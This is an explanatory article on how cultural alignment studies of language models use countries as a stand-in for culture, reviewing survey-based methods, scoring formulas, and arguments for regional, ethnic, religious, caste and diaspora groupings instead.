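# Countries as a stand-in for culture in language model alignment research

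## How country came to stand for culture in language model research

Cultural alignment is how closely a language model's answers match those of a given human group, as measured by a particular study. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. Much of that writing is in English, but people in nearly every country use the same few models. In the early 2020s, researchers began to measure whose outlook the models' answers resemble. This requires a human standard for comparison, and studies of values have usually used the average survey answers of a country's residents.

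Nationality then serves as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for culture. Few researchers who use it defend it as exact, and many apologize for it in their papers. They disagree about how badly it distorts the results and what could replace it.

### What a typical study does

Many of the human answers come from two questionnaires. The World Values Survey (WVS) is an international survey of attitudes that researchers repeat in waves. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2021, asked people, among other things, whether divorce, cheating on taxes or the death penalty can be justified. The Values Survey Module, by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, has 24 questions, many of them about work, such as how important it is to have a boss one can respect and how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss.

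In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2023) used the same basic steps as later studies. They took 19 moral topics and 55 countries from the WVS and averaged each country's answers on each topic, on a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable). They then asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, multiple-choice questions of the form "Do people in [Country] believe that [Topic] is", with three options from always to never justifiable. They asked each question five times, averaged the replies and correlated these averages with the national ones across 1,028 country-topic pairs.

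The correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Comparing the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to approving and disapproving sentences about each country, instead of using multiple choice, raised it to 0.41. When no country was named, the same model matched ratings by English speakers much better, at 0.79 to 0.85. Part of that gap comes from the questions, since the English list had more issues that nearly everyone agrees on, such as not killing people.

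The prompt has become a stock example. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, prints it with the blank written as [COUNTRY_NAME] and credits it to *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). But the prompts in that study begin "For an average American" (or Chinese, German, Japanese or Spanish person) and continue with one of Hofstede's questions. Other researchers write "You are a citizen of" and the country's name. With the "average" wording the model has to describe a population, and with the "citizen" wording it has to impersonate one of its members, but researchers score both against the same national averages.

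Researchers commonly ask a model each question with and without naming a country. Without the name, the answers show which group of people the model resembles by default. Adding the name, known as cultural prompting, shows how far the answers can move toward another group. A poor match without the name therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks information about a group, because its answers may match well once the country is named.

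### How to read a score

Hofstede's 24 questions yield six numbers per country, which he called dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Each comes from four questions. Power distance, roughly the degree to which people accept unequal authority, works out as

35 × (Q7 − Q2) + 25 × (Q20 − Q23) + a constant

Q7 is the average answer on how important it is that bosses consult their staff, and Q2 is the average on how important it is to have a boss one can respect. Q20 covers how often subordinates fear to contradict the boss, and Q23 covers whether firms should avoid giving anyone two bosses. When Cao and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the average American, they coded its replies as 2.5 for Q7 and 2 for each of the others. They set the constant to zero, so the score is 35 × (2.5 − 2) + 25 × (2 − 2) = 17.5. The whole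 score comes from the half-point difference between Q7 and Q2, which depends on how they read a Q7 reply that was split between "very important" and "of moderate importance".

They compared the model with each country by checking whether the six dimensions ranked in the same order for both. The rank correlation was 0.70 for the United States. For China, it was −0.77 with questions in English and 0.54 with questions in Chinese. Six numbers per country are weak evidence, and none of their correlations between model and country was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

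In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) added up the gaps between model and country scores on six dimensions, so zero means identical scores. They gave each of eight models the questionnaire 50 times for each of six countries and 50 times with no country named. With no country named, GPT-5 was 87 points from the United States, an average of under 15 per dimension, which they count as a close match. Cultural prompting cut the eight models' combined distance to the United States from 1,028 to 892 and to India from 1,276 to 991, but increased their distance to France from 1,310 to 1,489. When asked to answer as an average French person, every model scored closer to the United States than to France.

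Studies that use the WVS often score on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart that places countries along two axes. One runs from survival values to self-expression values, the other from traditional to secular values. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, took a procedure that Tao and colleagues had devised for OpenAI's proprietary models and repeated it on five models that anyone can download. It has these steps:

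1. Take ten questions, on matters such as happiness, trust, national pride and signing petitions, from the pooled World and European Values Surveys of 2005 to 2022.
2. Use principal component analysis, a technique that condenses correlated answers into a few axes, to find how much each question counts toward each of the two axes.
3. Average the positions of a country's respondents to get the country's point on the map.
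4. Put the same ten questions to the model, convert its answers with the same weights, and measure the straight-line distance between the two points.

Averaged over all countries, the distances came out as follows.

| Model | Without a country name | With "You are a citizen of" and the country |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.09 | 2.01 |
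| GPT-OSS (20B) | 2.79 | 1.69 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.15 | 1.78 |

Naming the country helped every model, but how much it can help depends on how far the country is from the model's default answers. With a prompt that software had tuned to shrink this distance, the larger GPT-OSS model moved 4.29 units closer to Jordan and only 0.14 closer to the United States, mainly because Jordan started much farther away. Eren and colleagues also caution that a model close to a country on ten forced-choice questions may not behave suitably in open conversation.

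A model can also score well on cultural alignment by chance. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Hofstede's questions to ten models, asking each to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers clustered around a middling profile whichever country the prompt named. India matched best by raw distance, but its human scores happen to lie near the average of all the countries, so a model that gave average answers to everything would match them too.

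To correct for this, they divided each country's distance from the global average by the model's distance from that country. The United States then scored highest at 1.99, compared with 1.13 for Germany, 1.02 for India and 0.59 for Bangladesh, the lowest. A model that always returned the global average would score 1, and 15 of the 20 countries fell below that.

### Demographic and semantic proxies

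Every study of this kind uses two stand-ins for culture, which Adilazuarda and colleagues call demographic and semantic proxies. A demographic proxy is a grouping of people that marks who shares a culture, such as country, language, religion, ethnicity or age. A semantic proxy is a subject area that shows what the culture contains, such as values, food, kinship or etiquette. The two are independent. For example, a study that tests a model on the festivals of one country uses country as the demographic proxy and festivals as the semantic one. The studies above use country and values.

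The survey by Adilazuarda and colleagues covers 90 papers from 2020 to 2024. They report that none explicitly defined culture. This is slightly too strong, because one of the papers, by Cao and colleagues, gives a one-line definition ("the combination of human beliefs, norms, and customs among groups"), though its choice of countries does not depend on it. Of the 90 papers, 37 used region as a demographic proxy for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. Region and language overlap heavily in practice, especially when the regions are countries. Religion, race and ethnicity appear mostly in work on how models stereotype a group, with little about the group's own culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues add that the choice of groupings follows Western debates about diversity, so caste, for example, seldom comes up.

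Of the 55 papers that used a semantic proxy, 25 (45%) dealt with emotions and values. This was the largest share, but not a "majority", as the survey calls it. One reason is that the WVS and similar instruments come ready-made. The survey found no studies on kinship, time, quantity or spatial relations, areas in which languages and customs differ a good deal.

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, examined a smaller set of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024, which they present as illustrative of the field rather than a full survey. Of these, 36% used nationality as a demographic proxy. In discussing their limitations, 37% of the papers questioned their proxy in some way, and 28% specifically described it as too coarse to capture variation within groups.

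Language has a much larger share in the newest survey, *CultureMINE* (September 2026), where 72.8% of papers use language as their main proxy, 22.2% use a country or wider region, and 5% use anything else. These figures don't establish that researchers are moving away from countries. *CultureMINE* reviews datasets and methods for improving systems, much of which probably starts from text in a given language, and it assigns each paper a single main proxy, whereas the 2024 survey had a category for papers that used both. The figures do show that the field has tried little besides language and geography, and that geographic coverage is thin. Among 50 papers that each covered at most ten places, 70 of the 79 places appeared five times or fewer.

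### The country design in 2026

Researchers began using countries to stand for cultures largely because their data was sorted by country. Ramezani and Xu said they did so because earlier work had, and because of the scale of the moral surveys then available. They acknowledged that a country does not represent all the cultures within it, and that averaging reduces a range of views to a single value.

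Three years later, researchers often use countries to represent cultures solely because earlier studies did. *Cultural Authenticity* (April 2026) draws on open-ended answers about what people consider most important in their own culture, rather than a fixed values questionnaire, but it still sorts respondents into nine countries because this is the norm in the field. Eren and colleagues define culture as norms and a way of life that "major groups in a population" learn and share, and then compute one point per country.

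*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (June 2026) also appeals to common practice to justify treating countries as cultures, but its choice has a better basis. Its main questions concern units of temperature, distance, speed, size and price, which are standard throughout a country. Each question therefore has a single right answer for everyone who lives there, which may not be true of questions about attitudes to divorce or authority.

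Researchers now take three positions on using countries to stand for culture. Some keep the country as the unit of culture because national averages differ in ways worth measuring and comparable data exist for many countries. Others want to use regional, ethnic, religious, diaspora or generational groups instead because national labels obscure differences within a country, as *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) argues. Still others, including Zhou and colleagues, argue that culture is something people create by interacting, not a trait of any population, so finer groupings would not be enough to capture it.

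## The case for keeping the country as the unit

Most language model researchers who use countries to stand for cultures treat the choice as a convenience. Some psychologists and political scientists argue that nations are the main units of culture. Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, defend this view against the objection that people within a country differ too much for the label to mean anything. Their first reply is that culture, by definition, belongs to a group, so differences between individuals can't count as evidence against a national culture.

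### Nations as centers of gravity

Akaliyski and colleagues compare a national culture to a gravitational field that pulls people who grow up in a country toward its typical values. Other groups pull on them too, but the values of these subcultures stay close to the nation's. On this view, Catholics and Protestants in the same country may differ, but both should resemble their compatriots more than fellow believers abroad.

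Evidence for keeping the country as the unit comes from the World Values Survey (WVS). In a plot of individuals by their values, people clustered in rings around their nation's average. Groups within five large countries also clustered by country. Ethnic, linguistic, religious and other social groupings explained almost none of the variation in values beyond what country already explained.

Another of their results depends on what they call the "miracle of aggregation". They averaged people's answers by town or region and found that country accounted for most of the differences between those averages. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the variance in some value has three parts: 15 units between countries, 5 between towns in the same country and 80 between people in the same town. Country then explains 15% of the variance among individuals. Now replace the individuals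 with town averages, each based on 100 residents. Averaging divides the person-to-person part by 100, from 80 to 0.8, and leaves the other parts alone. The share that country explains becomes

15 / (15 + 5 + 0.8) = 72%

People's values are the same in both calculations. The higher figure shows that towns in the same country resemble each other, but their residents may still disagree widely. Akaliyski and colleagues regard the differences between individuals as random noise and arbitrary variation. That is reasonable when comparing societies, but much less so when building a chatbot for one of their residents.

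Averaging by town also hides groups that live in every town, such as young people, because their views disappear into each town's average. The finding about ethnic, religious and other groupings partly answers this, because it comes from examining such groups directly. But it measures only what they add once country is accounted for. Most Poles are Catholic and most Thais are Buddhist, so religion and country overlap, and accounting for country first attributes the overlap to country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) found that, in Europe, country and social background each helped to explain how closely models match individuals' values.

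Much of the support for the gravity view comes from a small circle of researchers. Welzel, who co-wrote *Nationology* (2021), is a vice-president of the World Values Survey Association, according to the association's notice of the paper. Michael Minkov, one of his three co-authors, had published a similar result with Hofstede in 2012. Hofstede's list of *Major publications* gives part of that publication's title as "Homogeneous National Clusters of In-Country Regions".

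### How a country could shape values

In his 2011 essay *The concept of culture*, published by BBVA OpenMind, Hofstede writes that children learn most of their basic values before the age of ten, from family, neighborhood and early schooling. Their parents learned theirs at the same age, so values change only over generations. This explains why values last, but families and neighborhoods are local, so something else has to make values similar across a country.

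People in a country are usually thought to share a culture because the same institutions reach all of them. Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, mention schooling, laws, work organizations, family relations and language. Unsigned course notes from TeaCamp add mass media and national armies. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of psychological research, offers a historical explanation, which is that nations typically form around an ethnic core. If so, part of what looks like national culture may be the culture of the largest or most powerful ethnic group, which is one reason critics distrust national averages.

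Smith and Bond treat a country's score as a sign of an underlying structure that its residents share, whatever each of them believes. They don't think these institutions need to make people agree. Two people can attend the same kind of school and live under the same laws, yet hold opposite views of authority. This account is easier to reconcile with large differences between individuals than the gravity metaphor is.

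The main evidence for keeping the country as the unit is that national scores predict other national facts. Smith and Bond cite a meta-analysis of research on individualism–collectivism, roughly how far people put their own goals before those of their group. It found 87 significant effects at the national level, with an average size of 0.46. Hofstede counts more than 400 significant correlations for five of his dimensions, including one between power distance and income inequality. These correlations suggest that the scores measure something real about countries, but they can't separate the effects of schools, laws, the media and national wealth, which itself correlates with individualism.

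### The objection that borders are accidents

*Hire Your Anthropologist!* draws on the anthropologists Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson to argue that nation-states are political constructions. Colonization, migration and economic change shaped them, so there is no reason to expect their borders to separate one culture from another.

Defenders can accept this history. They reply that even an arbitrary border can create cultural differences, because people on each side grow up with different schools, laws and media. If they are right, regions should resemble others in their own country more than they resemble regions just across the border.

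Obradovich, Özak and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding the measurement of culture with a sample of two billion humans*, measured cultural differences between countries without using a values survey. They collected nearly 60,000 interests that Facebook infers about its users to sell advertising. They then calculated the share of users in each country who had each interest and measured how far apart the resulting profiles were. Across 69 countries, these distances correlated at 0.54 with distances based on the World Values Survey (WVS), so the two methods measure overlapping but different things.

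Obradovich and colleagues found that every European region in their data, except Flanders in Belgium and County Donegal in Ireland, was culturally closest to another region of its own country. Even Catalonia, which has a strong independence movement, was closer to every other Spanish region than to France or Italy. The researchers attribute both exceptions to border changes. Belgium and the Netherlands split the province of Limburg in the 1830s, and the border between Donegal and Northern Ireland dates from the 1920s.

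This is good evidence that borders matter, and it comes from a different source than the WVS. But the two exceptions also show that a century or more of separate institutions doesn't always outweigh older ties. Germany's regions split into two clusters that closely follow the old border between East and West. That border lasted about four decades and seems to have left a cultural divide that outlived it, as the defenders' mechanism would predict, but the split also counts against treating present-day Germany as one unit. India's regions split into three clusters that roughly follow language families.

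The method probably favors countries somewhat, since what people watch and buy depends on what is broadcast and sold where they live. The cross-border comparison also covers only Europe. Obradovich and colleagues compared regions within 18 countries and found larger regional differences in the developing countries than in the developed ones. The defenders' reply may therefore be least convincing for former colonies, where the objection to borders is strongest.

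### Averages describe societies

Hofstede himself defended national averages more narrowly, as a way to compare countries. In the 1970s he had more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM employees in 40 countries. He first looked for patterns among individuals, but the data made much more sense when he compared countries' average answers. His dimensions are patterns among those averages. Applying them to individuals is an ecological fallacy, which is sociologists' term for inferring something about individuals from their group's average.

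People vary around an average, and two answers that go together across countries may also be unrelated across people, or related in the opposite direction. In 1950, the sociologist William Robinson showed that US states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants themselves were less likely to be literate. Immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

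Hofstede complained that researchers kept mistakenly applying his dimensions to individuals. He cites a 2006 review of 180 studies that used his framework, 100 of which had done so. In his view, individuals have personalities, which culture only partly influences, rather than cultures of their own.

His reply defends national averages against the charge that they misdescribe individuals, but it also limits how language model researchers can use them. They can ask whether a model describes the average French answer correctly, but they can't use that average to decide what a particular French user wants. Even scoring a model on Hofstede's dimensions is questionable, because the formulas are meant for averages over many people. Cao and colleagues applied them to one set of replies for each country. Luther and Brown averaged 50 runs for each prompt, but repeated runs of one model are not equivalent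 to answers from 50 different people.

### Real units or the best-measured ones

Smith and Bond say that cross-cultural researchers have focused on nations for "purely pragmatic reasons", chiefly because the data come in that form. In 2002, Hofstede agreed with critics that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but said that they are usually the only ones available for comparison. But Bond later co-wrote the gravity paper, which defends nations as meaningful units in their own right.

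A critic can accept that countries are the best-measured units without accepting that they are real cultural units. If good measurement is their only advantage, researchers should switch to regions or religions once they have good data on them. But if countries are real cultural units, people should still sort largely by country in the new data, as the European regions did on Facebook.

One practical reason to keep the country as the unit is sample size. Survey organizations try to represent a country's whole population, and they rarely interview enough people from any one group within it to describe that group reliably. A national sample of 1,500 would include about 45 people from a minority that makes up 3% of the population. Obradovich and colleagues judge that fine-grained representative surveys around the world would cost too much.

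A second argument is that national data let researchers compare results across many places and across studies. This advantage leads even researchers who start from languages to use countries. *Self-Alignment* (2024) aimed to improve how well models match the values of different language communities. To use the WVS as its standard, it had to pair each test language with one country, while acknowledging that languages don't map onto single countries. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) instead classifies cultures by geographical region and keeps everything in English, which at least keeps researchers from mistaking the effect of changing the language for an effect of culture.

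Laws and products also often follow national borders. A chatbot needs the user's country to answer questions about taxes, tenancy or the legal drinking age, and companies often launch and adapt products country by country. The fit is imperfect, since US states have their own laws and many EU rules apply in all 27 member states. Still, country is a sensible starting point for localization (fitting a system to a stated audience and use), even if the people of a country share no single culture.

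### Country against age and gender

Borders may also help to predict everyday judgments that no law covers. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, compared the effect of country with that of age and gender, in both models and people. They wrote short scenes in which a local norm conflicts with someone's preference. At a meal in India, for example, a guest can either wait for the host to begin or eat while the food is hot. They produced 318,720 versions by varying both people's age and gender, and whether the person choosing came from the same country, a nearby one or a distant one. They also varied which of the two held the preference. Six models then had to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

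Country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models allowed the preference between 2.7% and 35.2% of the time, depending on where the scene took place. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that some of that range comes from differences between the scenes, because those set in one country may involve religious ritual while those set in another involve tipping. The choice of model also mattered more than country.

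They then asked 200 people in five countries what they themselves would do in 63 of the scenes and what most people would consider appropriate. The country of the scene was the strongest predictor of their answers, followed by the participant's country. The participant's country is the better test of culture, since it doesn't depend on which norm the scene was about.

Age and gender had no significant effect, but the analysis may understate their influence. Borah and colleagues measured each factor by how much worse their statistical model fitted without it. Removing age and gender changed the fit by exactly zero, which is implausible in real data. This is probably because they kept a combined term for the participant's and the other person's demographics, which could account for the same effects as the terms they removed.

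| Participants' country | Hofstede's individualism score | Would follow the preference themselves | Say most people would find that appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 38 | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| India | 48 | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| South Africa | 65 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 91 | 22.9% | 26.8% |

Brazilians would put the preference first an estimated 42% of the time, compared with about 24% for Indians, so country is a useful predictor. But a system that gave every Brazilian the majority answer, which is to follow the norm, would still be wrong 42% of the time. A national score may also explain little, since India and the United Kingdom have the same rate in the table despite very different individualism scores.

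Participants agreed least when judging scenes set in their own country, where the more popular option received about 80% of the answers on average, compared with 88% to 91% for scenes set elsewhere. Borah and colleagues point to earlier findings that people see more variety within their own group than in others, so the higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that foreign norms are more uniform. The instructions also told participants which option followed the local expectation, so people who knew nothing about Afghanistan could agree by deferring to that expectation.

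In their own country, people often recognized a norm that they wouldn't follow. In one scene, a friend waves someone ahead in a queue at a Brazilian market. Between 60% and 80% of the Brazilian participants said that most people would find it appropriate to accept, but at most 20% said they would accept themselves. The percentages suggest only about five answers per version, so the exact figures are imprecise. The models mostly chose to accept, which matched the norm but not what most participants said they would do. Across all the scenes, the best model's uncertainty correlated only 0.24 with how divided people were.

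The study by Borah and colleagues supports using country as a predictor, but not assuming that each country has a single correct answer. It also doesn't show that country is the best grouping, because Borah and colleagues tested it only against age and gender. They list religion, ethnicity, class and caste among the factors they left out.

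## The case for regional, ethnic, religious, diaspora and generational units

A country's average answer can be one that nobody in the country would give. Suppose a survey asks people how justifiable divorce is, on a scale from 1 to 10. In one country, 60% of people answer 9 and 40% answer 2, so the national mean is 6.2. One model answers 6 and another answers 9.

| Model's answer | Distance from the national mean | Average distance from a resident |
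|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

If 60% of a country's residents answer 9 to a survey question and 40% answer 2, the national average is 6.2. A study that compares models with national averages would score a model that answers 6 above one that answers 9, although 6 is at least 3 points from every resident's answer. The model that answers 9 is closer to residents on average, at 2.8 points away rather than 3.4, because it agrees with most of them.

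It is also 7 points from the other 40%. A researcher who squared the distances, so that large misses counted for more, would prefer 6, because its average squared distance is 11.8 rather than 19.6. No single answer can suit this population, so critics of national averages want to divide it into smaller groups.

Dividing a country into groups helps only if people disagree along the lines of the division. Suppose a country has two regions of equal size, and 60% of its people answer 9 to a question while the rest answer 2. If the split is the same in both regions, each region has the same mean as the country, and that mean still describes nobody. If 80% answer 9 in the north and 40% do in the south, a model that answered 9 in the north and 2 in the south would be off by 2.1 points on average, compared with 2.8 for a model that answered 9 everywhere. Most of the disagreement would still be within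 the regions. The case for any alternative unit therefore depends on where people disagree, which varies by topic.

### The groupings on offer

Reviews of the field name groupings that could replace or supplement country. Adilazuarda and colleagues list groupings that researchers have used or could use as demographic proxies for culture. In *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024) sort 127 natural language processing (NLP) papers by the elements of culture they cover, which include dialects and demographic traits. They find that most work still relies on standard languages or national borders.

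Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025) cover more than 300 papers in *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*. They reach a similar conclusion about machine translation and suggest adapting translations to generations, regional dialects and groups with their own vocabulary.

| Unit | Named by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Adilazuarda and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Pawar and colleagues | Southern and northern China |
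| Ethnicity | Adilazuarda and colleagues | The Masai |
| Religion | Adilazuarda and colleagues | Muslims |
| Caste | Adilazuarda and colleagues, as a gap in the usual list | Dalits in India |
| Class | Adilazuarda and colleagues, Liu and colleagues | The Indian middle class |
| Language community | All three | Speakers of African American English |
| Generation | All three | Gen Z |

Diaspora is missing from the table because neither Adilazuarda and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues list it.

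### Region, class and caste

Of these units, region requires the smallest change from current practice. Liu and colleagues give the example of tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north, so a question about "Chinese" tofu pudding has no single right answer. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite a test of commonsense reasoning in Indonesian that covers only the Jakarta area, because its makers thought a general culture was hard to define even within one country. The data needed to group people by region often already exist. The WVS, for example, records where in a country each respondent lives, so researchers can regroup existing answers by region.

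A regional average fails in the same way as a national one when people within each region disagree. It also works poorly for large cities. Jakarta draws people from all over Indonesia, so living there is weak evidence of the customs someone grew up with.

Class divides people who live in the same place. Liu and colleagues point out that a household with an income below $50 a month probably owns different things from one with $5,000. Surveys routinely ask about income and education, so data are plentiful, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference is cultural, since a family without a refrigerator may want one as much as anyone else. Class also depends on country, because a middle-class income in India would be very low in Switzerland. Researchers would therefore have to combine class with country, as in "the Indian middle class".

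Researchers seldom study caste because, as Adilazuarda and colleagues observed, they choose groupings that follow Western debates about diversity. In India, caste still influences whom people marry and often what they eat, which makes it at least as plausible a marker of shared culture as the groupings researchers do use.

Some research examines how language models portray castes. Adilazuarda and colleagues describe a study in which models wrote conversations between characters of different castes, and the conversations contained significant biases and stereotypes. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of Indian caste and religious stereotypes and a study of how GPT-4's stories represent caste and religion. Measuring cultural alignment with a caste would instead require answers from its members, and it would be hard to decide which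 castes to survey, since India's official category of Scheduled Castes alone covers more than a thousand.

### Ethnic and language communities

A national standard can easily become the standard of the largest ethnic group. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, aimed to align models with the values of Sri Lankan society. They surveyed 205 people online about 51 candidate values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. Sinhalese people made up 162 (79%) of the respondents. A value could therefore pass if 64% of the Sinhalese respondents endorsed it and nobody else did.

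Muthugala and colleagues set a low threshold for agreement because, they reasoned, requiring two-thirds would remove values that are widely held but vary between communities. But a low threshold also admits values that many people reject. Spirituality passed with 56% agreement, although it was the value on which ethnic groups differed most clearly. Models trained on the resulting data learn it as a Sri Lankan value.

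The same survey shows why replacing the national figure with ethnic ones is difficult. It included only three Burghers, members of a small community partly descended from European colonists. With the formula that Muthugala and colleagues use, an even split among three people would have a margin of error of about 42 percentage points, even at 85% confidence, a looser standard than the usual 95%. Many of the values also differed little by ethnicity. Politeness, family and respect for elders had high support in every group, so separate ethnic profiles would add little on those topics.

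Researchers can avoid small subsamples by studying one community from the start. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for the Igbo, a people who live mainly in southeastern Nigeria. It scores the quality of a model's Igbo separately from its cultural knowledge, because a model can write the language fluently and still get wrong what an expression means to the people who use it. Such a benchmark offers no comparison with other communities, so a low score may mean that a model does badly on Igbo culture in particular, or that it would do equally badly on the culture of any Nigerian community.

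Better language skills don't reliably bring closer cultural alignment either. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compares how well models perform in a language with how closely their answers match the values of its speakers. Google's Gemma models improved on both measures together in every language tested. For OpenAI's models, the relationship outside English was negative or statistically insignificant. So a developer who improves a model's Danish can't assume its answers will become more typical of Danes.

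A standard language is also a broad unit, since Portuguese is the main language of both Portugal and Brazil. Dialects are narrower. Liu and colleagues note that a dialect can belong to a locality (Hessian German), a country (Tunisian Arabic) or a community (African American English).

Most dialect datasets, however, consist of translations between the dialect and the standard language. They can show whether a model understands the speakers, but they contain little about what the speakers value. Many dialects are also mainly spoken, so little of them appears in training text.

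### Religion

Religion crosses national borders, and international surveys routinely ask about it. White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, tested whether world religions give their followers a shared "superethnic" identity. They used WVS answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries, collected between 2005 and 2019, according to the London School of Economics summary *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*.

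They compared groups with the Cultural Fixation Index, which adapts a measure that geneticists use to compare populations. It gives the share of variation in answers that lies between groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size answer yes to a question. Overall, half answer yes, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's share differs from the overall share by 0.1, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The index is 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04. It would be 0 if both groups answered alike, and 1 if everyone in one group said yes and everyone in the other said no.

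White and colleagues found that people who shared a religion gave more similar answers than people who didn't, both within a country and across countries. This held even when they left out explicitly religious questions. Country still predicted people's answers better than religion did.

These results are compatible with the claim by Akaliyski and colleagues that Catholics and Protestants resemble their compatriots more than they resemble fellow believers abroad. A Polish Catholic may resemble a Brazilian Catholic more than a Brazilian of another faith, but resemble a Polish Protestant most of all. The study therefore supports using religion alongside country, but not in place of it.

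How much religion adds probably depends on the religion. LSE reports that Christians, Jews and Buddhists were similar to non-religious people in many respects, while Hindus, Druze and people who worship ancestors were very different from them. Some of that difference may be due to country rather than religion, since most of the world's Hindus live in India.

How much countries differ also depends on the topic. *Religion and global cultural diversity* applies the same index to the WVS and its European counterpart. Countries differed five to ten times as much on the importance of religion as on the importance of family, politics or hard work. A model that gave the same answer for every country might therefore do reasonably well on family but would fail badly on religion.

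Large surveys ask people directly how important religion is to them. In conversation, a model may never bring it up. Wingate and colleagues measured how often models mention religion when people ask for everyday moral and personal advice, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity. They worked as follows:

1. They collected 343 questions, mostly from real conversations with ChatGPT and partly from members of faith communities. None was directly about religion.
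2. They asked 1,125 people in the United States to rate ten questions each by whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders.
3. They kept the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch between these expectations and what models did.
4. They put those questions to 27 models, and another model checked the answers for any mention of religion.

On average, the models scored 0.084 on a scale where 0 means no mention of religion and 1 means some mention, or roughly one answer in twelve. Wingate and colleagues chose these questions for the large mismatch between people's expectations and the models' behavior, so the score doesn't show how often models leave out religion in general. Across all 343 questions, the correlation between expectations and behavior was only 0.26, so models were not much more likely to mention religion when people expected it more.

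The survey also asked about a conversation "between two ordinary people", so the answers don't show what people want from a chatbot. The scoring may have been stricter than intended. Naming a religious leader was supposed to earn full credit, but a GPT-5.4 answer that suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor" scored zero. The paper is also inconsistent about grief. Its abstract lists grief among the topics on which models rarely mention religion, but its results section puts it among those with higher scores.

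The most useful finding for choosing a unit is that more religious respondents expected more references to religion. People in one country therefore differ over what a good answer should contain, and a national average would hide this. But the scoring treats all religions as one, so an answer that mentions confession earns full credit even if the person asking is a Muslim. The study shows that religiosity matters, but not whether developers should distinguish between Catholics, Muslims and Jews.

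### Peoples divided by a border

Some communities live on both sides of a border because states drew it through the community's territory. Benchmarks sorted by country can't test whether a model understands that the people on both sides are one community, because the model could describe them correctly in each country without connecting the two. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) relates this problem to "methodological nationalism", social scientists' term for treating the nation-state as the natural unit of social life.

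One study tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on nine communities that live in both southwestern China and neighboring countries, such as the Hani, known as the Akha in Thailand. For each community, the models answered eleven open questions in English and Chinese, and separate yes-or-no questions about cross-border ties. In one case, a model's yes-or-no answer confirmed that the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, but its answer to an open question about that culture denied any cross-border connection.

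In 33% of the 396 open answers, the model reduced the community to one country, for example by presenting it mainly as a Chinese minority. The rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 in English and 62.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in Chinese. Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause. Sun and colleagues scored the open answers from 4 to 12 for how well they represented the cross-border community. The average was 8.50 when the model had answered the matching factual question correctly and 8.35 when it hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If Sun and colleagues are right, teaching models more facts about these communities wouldn't be enough.

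The difference between languages is harder to interpret. China officially recognizes all nine communities as ethnic groups, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese therefore has a ready-made national category for each. Someone who asks about the Hani in Chinese may also mean the group in China, in which case an answer about China is reasonable.

Sun and colleagues also found that belonging to a community doesn't make someone an authority on all of it. At first, they let either community members or people trained in ethnology check the scores. They later required both, because members often knew their local customs but not the historical or linguistic ties across the border. Anyone who replaces country with ethnicity will have the same difficulty deciding who can speak for the whole group.

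### Diasporas

National averages don't specifically describe migrants and their descendants. For someone of Turkish descent in Germany, the Turkish average describes people who live in Turkey, and the German average mostly describes people without Turkish roots. The WVS asks whether respondents or their parents immigrated, but, as with other small minorities, national samples rarely include enough people from one country of origin to analyze separately.

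Studies that compare a model's answers with a diaspora's own values are hard to find. Researchers studying migrants and AI have looked instead at what people use chatbots for. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026), which concerns students adapting to a new country, cites a study in which migrants in Finland saw conversational AI as a way to reflect on their identity and stay connected to a culture.

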